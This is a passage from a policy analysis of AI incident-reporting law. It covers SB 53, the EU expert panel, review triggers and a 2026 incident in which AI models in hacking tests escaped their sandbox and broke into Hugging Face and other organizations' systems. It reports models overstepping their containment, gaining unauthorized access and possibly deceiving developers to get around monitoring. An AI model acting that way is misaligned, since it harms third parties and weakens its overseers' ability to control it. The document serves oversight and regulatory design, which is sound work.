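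This premise used to be reasonable because, until recently, a model caused harm mainly through the people who used it, and before release those people were mostly the developer's own staff.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and looked for the test's answers on other organizations' computers.

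A later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The models ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

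Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations (Faegre Drinker, *AI Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). A setup error had given those models internet access. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents, or one in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters linked the May incident to OpenAI.

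Testing can be more dangerous than public use, because a developer may test its strongest models with the fewest restrictions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

### Why California's law did not apply

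Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Some accounts say this was because the models were still in testing, while Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the compute threshold. The statute's text, which AGORA reproduces, gives most support to a third explanation, that the definition of a "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event.

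| Kind of incident | Did the Hugging Face incident qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but the incident injured nobody |
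| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, check the incident against each element of the last category. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means they could find. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under California's law or under the New York and Illinois laws, which use the same definition.

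Their article came out before OpenAI's August account, in which the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. A lawyer could use that statement to argue that the incident did show increased risk. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

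Little in the law's text suggests that it exempts models in testing. A developer must report critical safety incidents involving any of its frontier models, released or not, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth category of incident and only to tests designed to elicit deception.

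The compute threshold is harder to rule out. OpenAI's two accounts don't give the training compute for either model, and if both took 10^26 operations or fewer, the reporting duty did not apply to them. When a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 with an earlier model, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied. Such general statements don't settle whether the duty applied, because a company also complies when a duty doesn't apply to it.

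Changing one fact at a time helps separate the explanations. If the models had already been on sale, or if California had set its threshold lower, at 10^25, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report, because nobody was hurt. But if the law had counted every loss of control, with or without injury, OpenAI would have had to report, provided at least one of the models was above the threshold. The threshold may therefore have been a second obstacle.

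### The premise behind the injury requirement

To find an unlisted premise after an incident, a reviewer can start with the condition that kept the rule from applying and ask what would make it seem harmless. Waiting for an injury before applying a rule seems tolerable if models act only in public, where users, victims and journalists can see less serious trouble and raise the alarm. It is much less tolerable if a model can act from inside a laboratory, because the developer's staff may be the only people who know the cause. Hugging Face found the break-in on its own, but OpenAI traced it to a test.

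The legislature came close to stating this premise. In one finding, it describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. In another, it expects reports to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, which could happen before deployment. The premise is therefore an inference from the first finding, not the law's declared position.

Earlier California bills and drafts relied less on this premise. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols before training began, according to the California State Assembly. A California State Senate press release on an early draft of SB 53 listed major cyberattacks and loss of control among the incidents companies would have to report. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California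 State Assembly.

The reviewer should then look for other provisions that rest on the same premise. The clearest example in SB 53 is the duty to publish a transparency report at deployment. OpenAI never meant to deploy the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, so that report would never have been required.

### What the law already requires before release

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", which is close to what happened in July. If a large developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

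Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but the requirement has gaps. A developer may replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one, and because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward a company for assessing risk less often or less carefully unless the law sets a minimum standard.

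The summaries are also confidential. The Office's yearly public report, which starts in 2027, covers only critical safety incidents. An employee who works on the risk of such incidents is legally protected when reporting to the attorney general, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger or that the company has broken the law.

So before release, the state receives forecasts of possible problems but reports of actual incidents only in extreme cases. Officials had to use other powers to learn more about the July incident. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. They could do this only because the incident was already public.

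### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

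OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising their costs, though he also thought such safeguards might be necessary. The legislature could largely avoid burdening smaller competitors by limiting the new duty to developers above the existing $500 million revenue threshold.

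The proposal has a different weakness as a way to monitor the premise. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described the California request as a duty to give affected parties prompt written notice. Notice helps a victim repair its systems, but it doesn't tell the state how often such incidents happen. It also leaves out escapes that affect no other organization, which could give the earliest warning.

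California appears not to have amended SB 53 in response. Lehane endorsed four other California bills, on subjects such as AI auditors and chatbots for children, but did not present any as a change to SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of "critical safety incident".

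### Unlisted, unchecked or ignored

After an accident that no indicator predicted, Leveson's method requires an explanation of why the monitoring missed it. The premise may have been missing from the list, listed but not checked, or checked and then ignored. Each fault needs a different fix, and California and OpenAI had different faults.

Before SB 53 passed, its committee analysis questioned California's premise that serious harm comes only after release. But no law or agency listed the premise as an assumption to monitor, with an indicator and a person responsible for checking it. More enforcement would not have helped, because the state had not specified what to check.

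OpenAI relied on the narrower premise that its test environment would contain the models, but it had evidence to the contrary. In late May, a team saw models reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the people who led its response to a related security problem in early July did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. The failure was mostly that warnings did not reach the people who could act on them, or did not persuade them to act.

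OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how well the software works, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause an activity when the most severe alerts go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the opposite of what happened in June, when doubt led to the test continuing.

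### What could have given warning

The best early sign would probably have been a count of containment failures, including harmless ones. In OpenAI's timeline, the first unintended internet access was on May 26 and the first access to Hugging Face accounts was on July 10, 45 days later. With a monthly count, the state would have learned of the May failure in June, while a quarterly count might have arrived after the break-in. An official might still not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff did not.

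A count also needs the number of test runs that somebody examined. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. For a rare event with probability p per run, the number of runs a company must review to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case is:

n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

At Anthropic's rate, n is about 141,000. A company with the same rate that reviewed only 1,000 runs would have a 98 percent chance of finding nothing, so the checker should record "unknown" rather than "holds". The formula assumes that runs are independent, but at OpenAI, models in separate runs shared what they had found. Anthropic's rate also reflects one setup error and may not apply elsewhere.

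The gap between internal and public models measures how long a capability exists where outsiders can't examine it. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on March 1, and the first public model to match its score appears on September 1. The gap, or internal lead, is 184 days. This measure works even for models that the company never releases, because any developer's public model can end the lead. It would not have predicted the Hugging Face incident, since some gap exists before almost every release. But a growing gap would make a law that applies only after deployment less useful each year. Developers would have to give the state their internal scores, probably in confidence.

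### A premise record for harm before release

The July incident did not disprove the belief that *catastrophic* harm comes only after release, because the damage was far below California's definition of a catastrophe. The first entry below therefore uses a lower bar, so that it can be disproved before many people are hurt. The 90-day limit in the second entry matches the usual interval between internal-use summaries. The deadlines are again illustrative.

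| Field | Harm during development | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | In the past 12 months, no model in training or testing has gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems | No large developer uses a model internally for more than 90 days before a public model matches its score |
| Provision | SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident" | SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report at deployment |
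| Origin | Inferred from the injury requirement and the finding on "post-deployment impacts" | Inferred from the timing of the report |
| If false | The state may not learn of harm from a model inside a laboratory | The strongest models run for months without a public report |
| How it could fail | Weak containment, setup errors or more capable agents, by the end of 2028 | Delayed releases, or research models never meant for release, by the end of 2028 |
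| Indicator | Confirmed cases, with containment failures and the number of runs reviewed | Days from first internal use to the first public model with an equal score on a named index |
| Failure point | One case | More than 90 days for any model |
| Evidence | Voluntary disclosures and victims' reports; companies that don't look will find nothing | Internal scores and dates, which developers can withhold |
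| Checker | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Result | Failed, July 21, 2026, on OpenAI's disclosure | Unknown |
| Response | The Office of Emergency Services proposes a wider definition to the legislature within 90 days | The Department of Technology advises the legislature within 90 days on a report due at first internal use |

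## Expert panels and official assessors

In the premise records so far, the "Checker" is either an independent panel that nobody has set up or "Nobody yet". Each record needs a named checker, because someone usually has to judge from the data whether a premise has failed. For example, when Anthropic disclosed that "most" of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, someone still had to judge whether its best models were among them.

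Several bodies already do related work. How useful each could be depends on what evidence it is allowed to see, who appoints it, whether it can issue a warning without being asked, and whether anyone is required to respond.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU has an expert panel with the legal power to issue alerts. Article 68 of the AI Act created it to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 experts for two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, so at most 12 can come from other countries, including the United States, Britain and China.

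The alarm is called a qualified alert. Under the law's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the procedure:

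1. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, on their own initiative.
2. They set out the facts and their reasons, give a contact point at the company, and add anything else they consider relevant.
3. A majority of all members, 31 if the panel has 60, must vote for the alert.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until the information arrives.
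5. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing the board of member states, uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, or require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

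The procedure has several weak points. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the panel can obtain a decision but can't compel action. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for company documents, but it doesn't require reasons for closing an alert.

To get a company's documents, the rapporteur (the panel member in charge of a task) needs the support of a third of the panel and then the AI Office's agreement. Only the rapporteur and the task's two contributors may see what the company sends. If an alert rested on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes for it would have to come from experts who had not read them. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may have no officially appointed rapporteur to make the request. They are also unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI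 Office has requested.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated November 25, 2026, describes the panel's work so far and mentions none. The panel has helped write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked both companies for all instances in which a model breached containment. This is close to the count of containment failures that could have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. The answers would be the companies' own accounts. An open letter described in Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including declared compute.

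Each alert concerns a particular model, but alerts on the Article 51 ground could also help test the law's assumption about training compute. A model can qualify under Article 51 through its capabilities even if its training compute is below the threshold of 10^25 operations. If the panel issued three alerts in a year about models below the threshold, that would be strong evidence that the threshold was missing models it was meant to catch. But neither Article 68 nor the regulation tells the panel to check the threshold at set intervals. The panel already advises on how to classify models, so it would be the natural group to carry out the regular reviews that Erben and colleagues recommended.

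### International reports and national institutes

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks, and the available safeguards. Governments agreed to it at the 2023 AI summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate its advisers. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. The report draws mainly on published research and makes no policy recommendations. It collects evidence, such as trends in training compute, that bears on several of the assumptions in AI rules, but it doesn't assess whether the facts behind a particular legal provision still hold.

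The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel is to produce one summary report a year, the first for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The founding resolution requires these reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and excludes military uses. The panel could therefore report that small training runs now produce dangerous models, but each government would have to notice for itself that this undermines its threshold.

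Some governments want a body that does more than review research. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international organization to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

National institutes can test models themselves. The American institute, CAISI, and the British one, AISI, need a developer's agreement to examine a closed model before release, but they can examine any open-weight model without asking. Their recent work on open models, such as AISI's July estimate of how far they lag in cybersecurity and CAISI's September examination of GLM-5.3, comes closest to testing a legal premise, namely that developers control their weights. But neither institute has to compare its results with a rule, and no legislature has to respond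 to the results. Both institutes also belong to governments with AI policies to defend, which could affect what they study and publish.

### An assessor inside a company

None of these bodies routinely sees a company's own research data. METR saw such data in 2026, when it assessed Anthropic at the company's invitation. Its team studied data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

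The assessment is the best existing example of the whole procedure because an outside checker tested a premise in a company policy, using a written threshold and a measure. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI.

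METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up, which is right at the threshold. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. People who accept the same data therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

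Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, outside access to the private version revealed uncertainty that the public report left out. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, but the company considered a figure above two plausible.

Those readers still can't check METR's answer, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions matter more because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some information secret because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. Its examples of commercially sensitive information are compute and training information,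 which a regulator needs to check a compute threshold.

A register could list a verdict like this as provisional, with the assessor's name and a note that the evidence is secret, until a second team has seen the same material. Legislators could also ask for the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

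METR's work also shows how important it is to have a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written before the assessment came out, Cotra warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while companies make few structured claims about risk that anyone could prove false. A dated premise with a stated failure point is such a claim. Cotra also notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, a problem that such a premise does not solve.

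### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, ties expert assessment to its rules much more tightly than any AI law does. Article 6 requires member countries to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene expert panels, which have a year to report. Three panels now do this work: one covers the atmosphere, one the effects on people and nature, and one substitute technologies and their costs.

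Members of the Montreal Protocol don't have to change its controls after an assessment, but the treaty makes changes fairly easy. They can adjust the timetable for any chemical it already covers, as well as the figure for how strongly that chemical depletes ozone, which, like a compute threshold, is a technical number in a legal text. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a qualified majority can adopt the adjustment. It then binds every member, normally six months after formal notice, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify.

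Members have used this power repeatedly. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990, after the first assessments, members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

An AI law could copy the fixed date, the standing panels, the duty to reassess the rules and the power to change a number without reopening the whole text, but the four-year interval would be too long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 1,300-fold in four years, so a capability that took 10^26 operations at one assessment would take under 10^23 at the next. A year's delay in reporting matters much less for CFCs, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades.

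The secrecy of the evidence is harder to work around. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the ozone-depleting chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because anyone with the right instruments can sample the air without relying on what factories report. Outsiders can't test an AI company's unreleased models in this way, so an AI panel would need a legal right to company data to make similar checks.

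| Body | What it may see | Who appoints it | Can it raise an alarm unasked? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Public evidence; company documents if the AI Office agrees, for three members | European Commission | Yes, by majority vote | The AI Office must decide within two weeks, but may close the alert |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mostly published research | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Only by publishing | No |
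| UN panel | Mostly published research | UN General Assembly | In its reports | No |
| CAISI and AISI | Open models, and closed models that companies share | Their governments | They can publish results | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, by invitation | Anthropic chose it | Yes, subject to redactions | No |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Published science, air measurements, industry information | Member countries | In their reports | Members must reassess the controls at least every four years |

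### Capture

Capture happens when an assessor starts to serve the interests of those it assesses, often without noticing. Money can lead to capture. METR takes donations and refuses payment from AI companies, though Chan and Huamani note that the companies give it access and free use of their models (tokens), which METR also uses for its own research. Access may matter more than money or tokens, because an assessor who offends a company might not get back in. So far METR has not acted as if captured. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. Anthropic still let METR in for the longer assessment, but it was free to refuse and could do so next time.

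Anthropic's conditions bar its evaluators from holding equity in the company. The EU regulation defines independence by an expert's employment and contracts during their term, and other interests only have to be declared publicly. An expert could therefore join an AI company the day after leaving the panel. A ban on such jobs for a year or two after leaving would help, though a very strict rule would exclude many of the people who understand how companies train frontier models. For company assessments, a regulator could choose the assessor and pay it from a levy on all large developers, and the law could guarantee the assessor access.

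Governments can capture a panel too. The Commission appoints the EU's experts, and the AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat, manages its members' conflicts of interest and decides what happens to its alerts. The panel has no other official recipient for an alert, even one that would embarrass the Office by showing that it had overlooked a dangerous model. Copying each alert to the European Parliament, in confidence where necessary, would add a second recipient.

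### False consensus

Experts can also agree because they rely on the same flawed evidence. Suppose five experts each have a 20 percent chance of misjudging a premise. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If their errors all come from the same flawed dataset, the majority will be wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single expert, yet their unanimous report will look more convincing than one expert's opinion.

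AI expertise is concentrated enough that there is a real danger of mistaking repeated findings for independent ones. Most of these bodies draw on the same few public indices. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is a partner of AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If all of them repeated METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, it would still be a single estimate. A panel should therefore trace each finding to its original data and count those sources rather than the reports that cite them.

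Voting rules can also hide disagreement. The EU panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object count as agreeing. This is convenient for approving minutes but a poor way to judge whether a threshold still works. A better method is for each expert to write down an answer and a probability privately before any discussion, and for the panel to publish the spread of answers and the dissenters' reasons. Brinsa reports that METR presented its central finding as the judgement of most of the staff who worked on it, so readers at least know that some were unconvinced.

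## Turning a failed premise into a review of the rule

An expert panel can report that a premise has failed, but the rule stays as it is until somebody with the power to change it acts. A review trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges a named body to reconsider a rule, preferably by a deadline. This makes inaction harder, though the body may still keep the rule after studying the evidence.

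### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What starts the review | Example of who must act, and by when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | A date in the law | California's Department of Technology reports by January 1 each year | The premise fails just after a review, or the review becomes a routine |
| Event | A defined occurrence, such as a theft of weights | An agency reports to the legislature within 90 days (illustrative) | The harm has already happened, or people dispute whether the event fits the definition |
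| Measured level | An indicator crosses a set value | An agency proposes a new threshold within 90 days (illustrative) | Noise, manipulation or a poor indicator |
| Expert alert | A vote by a panel | The EU's AI Office decides within two weeks | The experts lack evidence, or the office closes the alert |
| Expiry unless renewed | The law's own end date | The legislature votes before that date | A useful rule lapses by accident, or legislators renew it unread |
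| Automatic formula | A change in a published figure | The US Federal Trade Commission recalculates merger-filing thresholds every year | The formula rests on a premise of its own |

An event trigger works only if the event is well defined. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was an obvious reason to review California's law, yet the state said it fell short of a reportable incident. A very broad definition would trigger too many reviews. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they reached outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). No agency could hold a separate review for each, so the trigger would have to be a number of incidents within a period.

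Expiry puts the most pressure on a legislature, but it can remove a rule with broad support. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US security programme for high-risk chemical plants, lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

A formula can adjust a threshold without a vote. The merger thresholds follow US gross national product, which the government publishes anyway and no single company can do much to change. AI has no comparable figure. A formula that lowered the compute threshold as algorithms improved would need the yearly rate of improvement, and estimates of that rate range from threefold to sixtyfold.

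### California's yearly report

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether three definitions in SB 53 still fit: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It then sends its recommendations to the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that any change still needs the legislature's approval.

Earlier versions gave officials more power. Under SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to a new board's approval (California Legislature, *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*). An early draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General, according to a July 16, 2025 analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*). From 2027, the Attorney General's regulation would have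 defined "large developer". The 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until there was such a regulation, so a failure to act would not have left a gap in the law.

That draft also contained something very close to a review trigger for a capability premise. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to "promptly" send the legislature a proposal to address it. He could not extend the law to those developers himself. By September the legislature had replaced the Attorney General's power over the definition with the Department's yearly report, one of several changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to opponents' concerns. The final law has no equivalent of the duty to send a proposal.

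A recommendation may be enough in California but nearly useless in Congress, because legislatures differ in how quickly they can update laws. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update its law when necessary, whereas Congress can take years to make a change that most members want.

Review is slow even in California. The California Department of Technology agreed to review only comments submitted through its online form before June 1, 2026. The Hugging Face break-in came in July, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute on December 4. The Department can consider both, since the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence and developments", but the consultation closed too early for anyone to comment on either. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business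 and Professions Code*, an official register of reports owed to the legislature, listed due dates up to 2039 and showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

If legislators accept a recommendation made in January 2027 and pass a bill that year, the bill will normally take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the consultation closed. Evidence that arrives too late for one report can only be included in the next year's, which extends the delay to 31 months. An urgency bill takes effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

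### What the July incident set off

The state's larger review in 2026 happened outside this procedure. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Newsom issued an executive order in September reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch". Four outside experts advised on the resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

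Standards for all companies would depend much less on the compute threshold, so they may do more to address the failed premise than a new threshold would. But they are still recommendations, though Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The recommendations came four months after the incident, which is fast, but they came because a governor chose to act, which the law did not require.

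The September order also told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organizations that verify AI safety and one creating a registry of AI auditors. These laws could eventually supply some of the checkers that the premise records lack.

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker, would set an even faster schedule for review. Becker announced it on December 4 in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* and introduced it on December 7. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a leading company devotes to recursive self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. Focal News reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, and that independent evaluators would verify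 the companies' monthly reports.

An agency that can adjust the limits every quarter doesn't have to wait for a yearly report and a new statute. The Office would still need to know what evidence should move a limit, and in which direction. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, and that number also depends on a premise about capability. If a sixth company became equally dangerous, changing the two limits wouldn't bring it under the law.

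### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all put their compute and revenue figures in statute. A change in California would not apply in the other two states, so each legislature would normally have to vote to update its own figures. The Reason Foundation says SB 53's value depends on California continuing to update its definition of "frontier", and warns of a patchwork of state definitions. Such a patchwork could develop if the three legislatures update their laws at different times.

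Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendments to its definitions about three months later. That interval somewhat understates how long it takes to change a definition, because the hard part, negotiating the amendments with the legislature, was finished before she signed the act, as is often the case in New York.

New York also planned an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and issue a yearly report. That report would be a sensible place to check the compute threshold against the year's leading models.

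### The European power to amend

The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If drafting took six months, a new threshold could apply within nine to twelve months.

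The Act does not specify how to tell when a change is necessary. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires yearly checks of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. It sets no separate date for reviewing the threshold. Unlike California, the Commission has the power to change its threshold, but it has no equivalent to California's review date.

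The results so far are poor. In spring 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. Recital 111 of the Act already contained nearly the same wording. The Commission's guidelines that July kept the threshold at 10^25. In October, Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 9, 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

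The EU reopened the AI Act that summer. In June the Parliament adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. The threshold was still 10^25 when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December.

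Regnier's statement suggests one reason for the delay. He said that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Out-Law points out that the first development is a reason to raise the threshold and the second a reason to lower it. The Commission could therefore agree that the number is out of date but not on which way to move it. A premise record would help by stating the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to cover the most capable models, the evidence about DeepSeek is a reason to adopt a capability criterion rather than a different amount of compute.

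### Setting the trigger level

A trigger tied to a measured quantity has to go off before the quantity reaches the critical level, where the rule stops working. How much earlier depends on how fast the quantity grows and how slowly the government responds.

Suppose the quantity grows g-fold a year, and detection, review and enactment together take D years. If the trigger goes off at level T, the quantity will have reached T × g^D by the time the new rule applies. That must be no higher than the critical level C, so:

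T = C × g^(−D)

Suppose a state office can handle reports on 100 frontier models, and the number of models doubles every year. Detection takes three months, review six and enactment nine, a total of 18 months, so D is 1.5. The trigger should be set at 100 × 2^(−1.5), or about 35 models. If the office waits until there are 100 models, there will be about 283 by the time the new rule is enacted.

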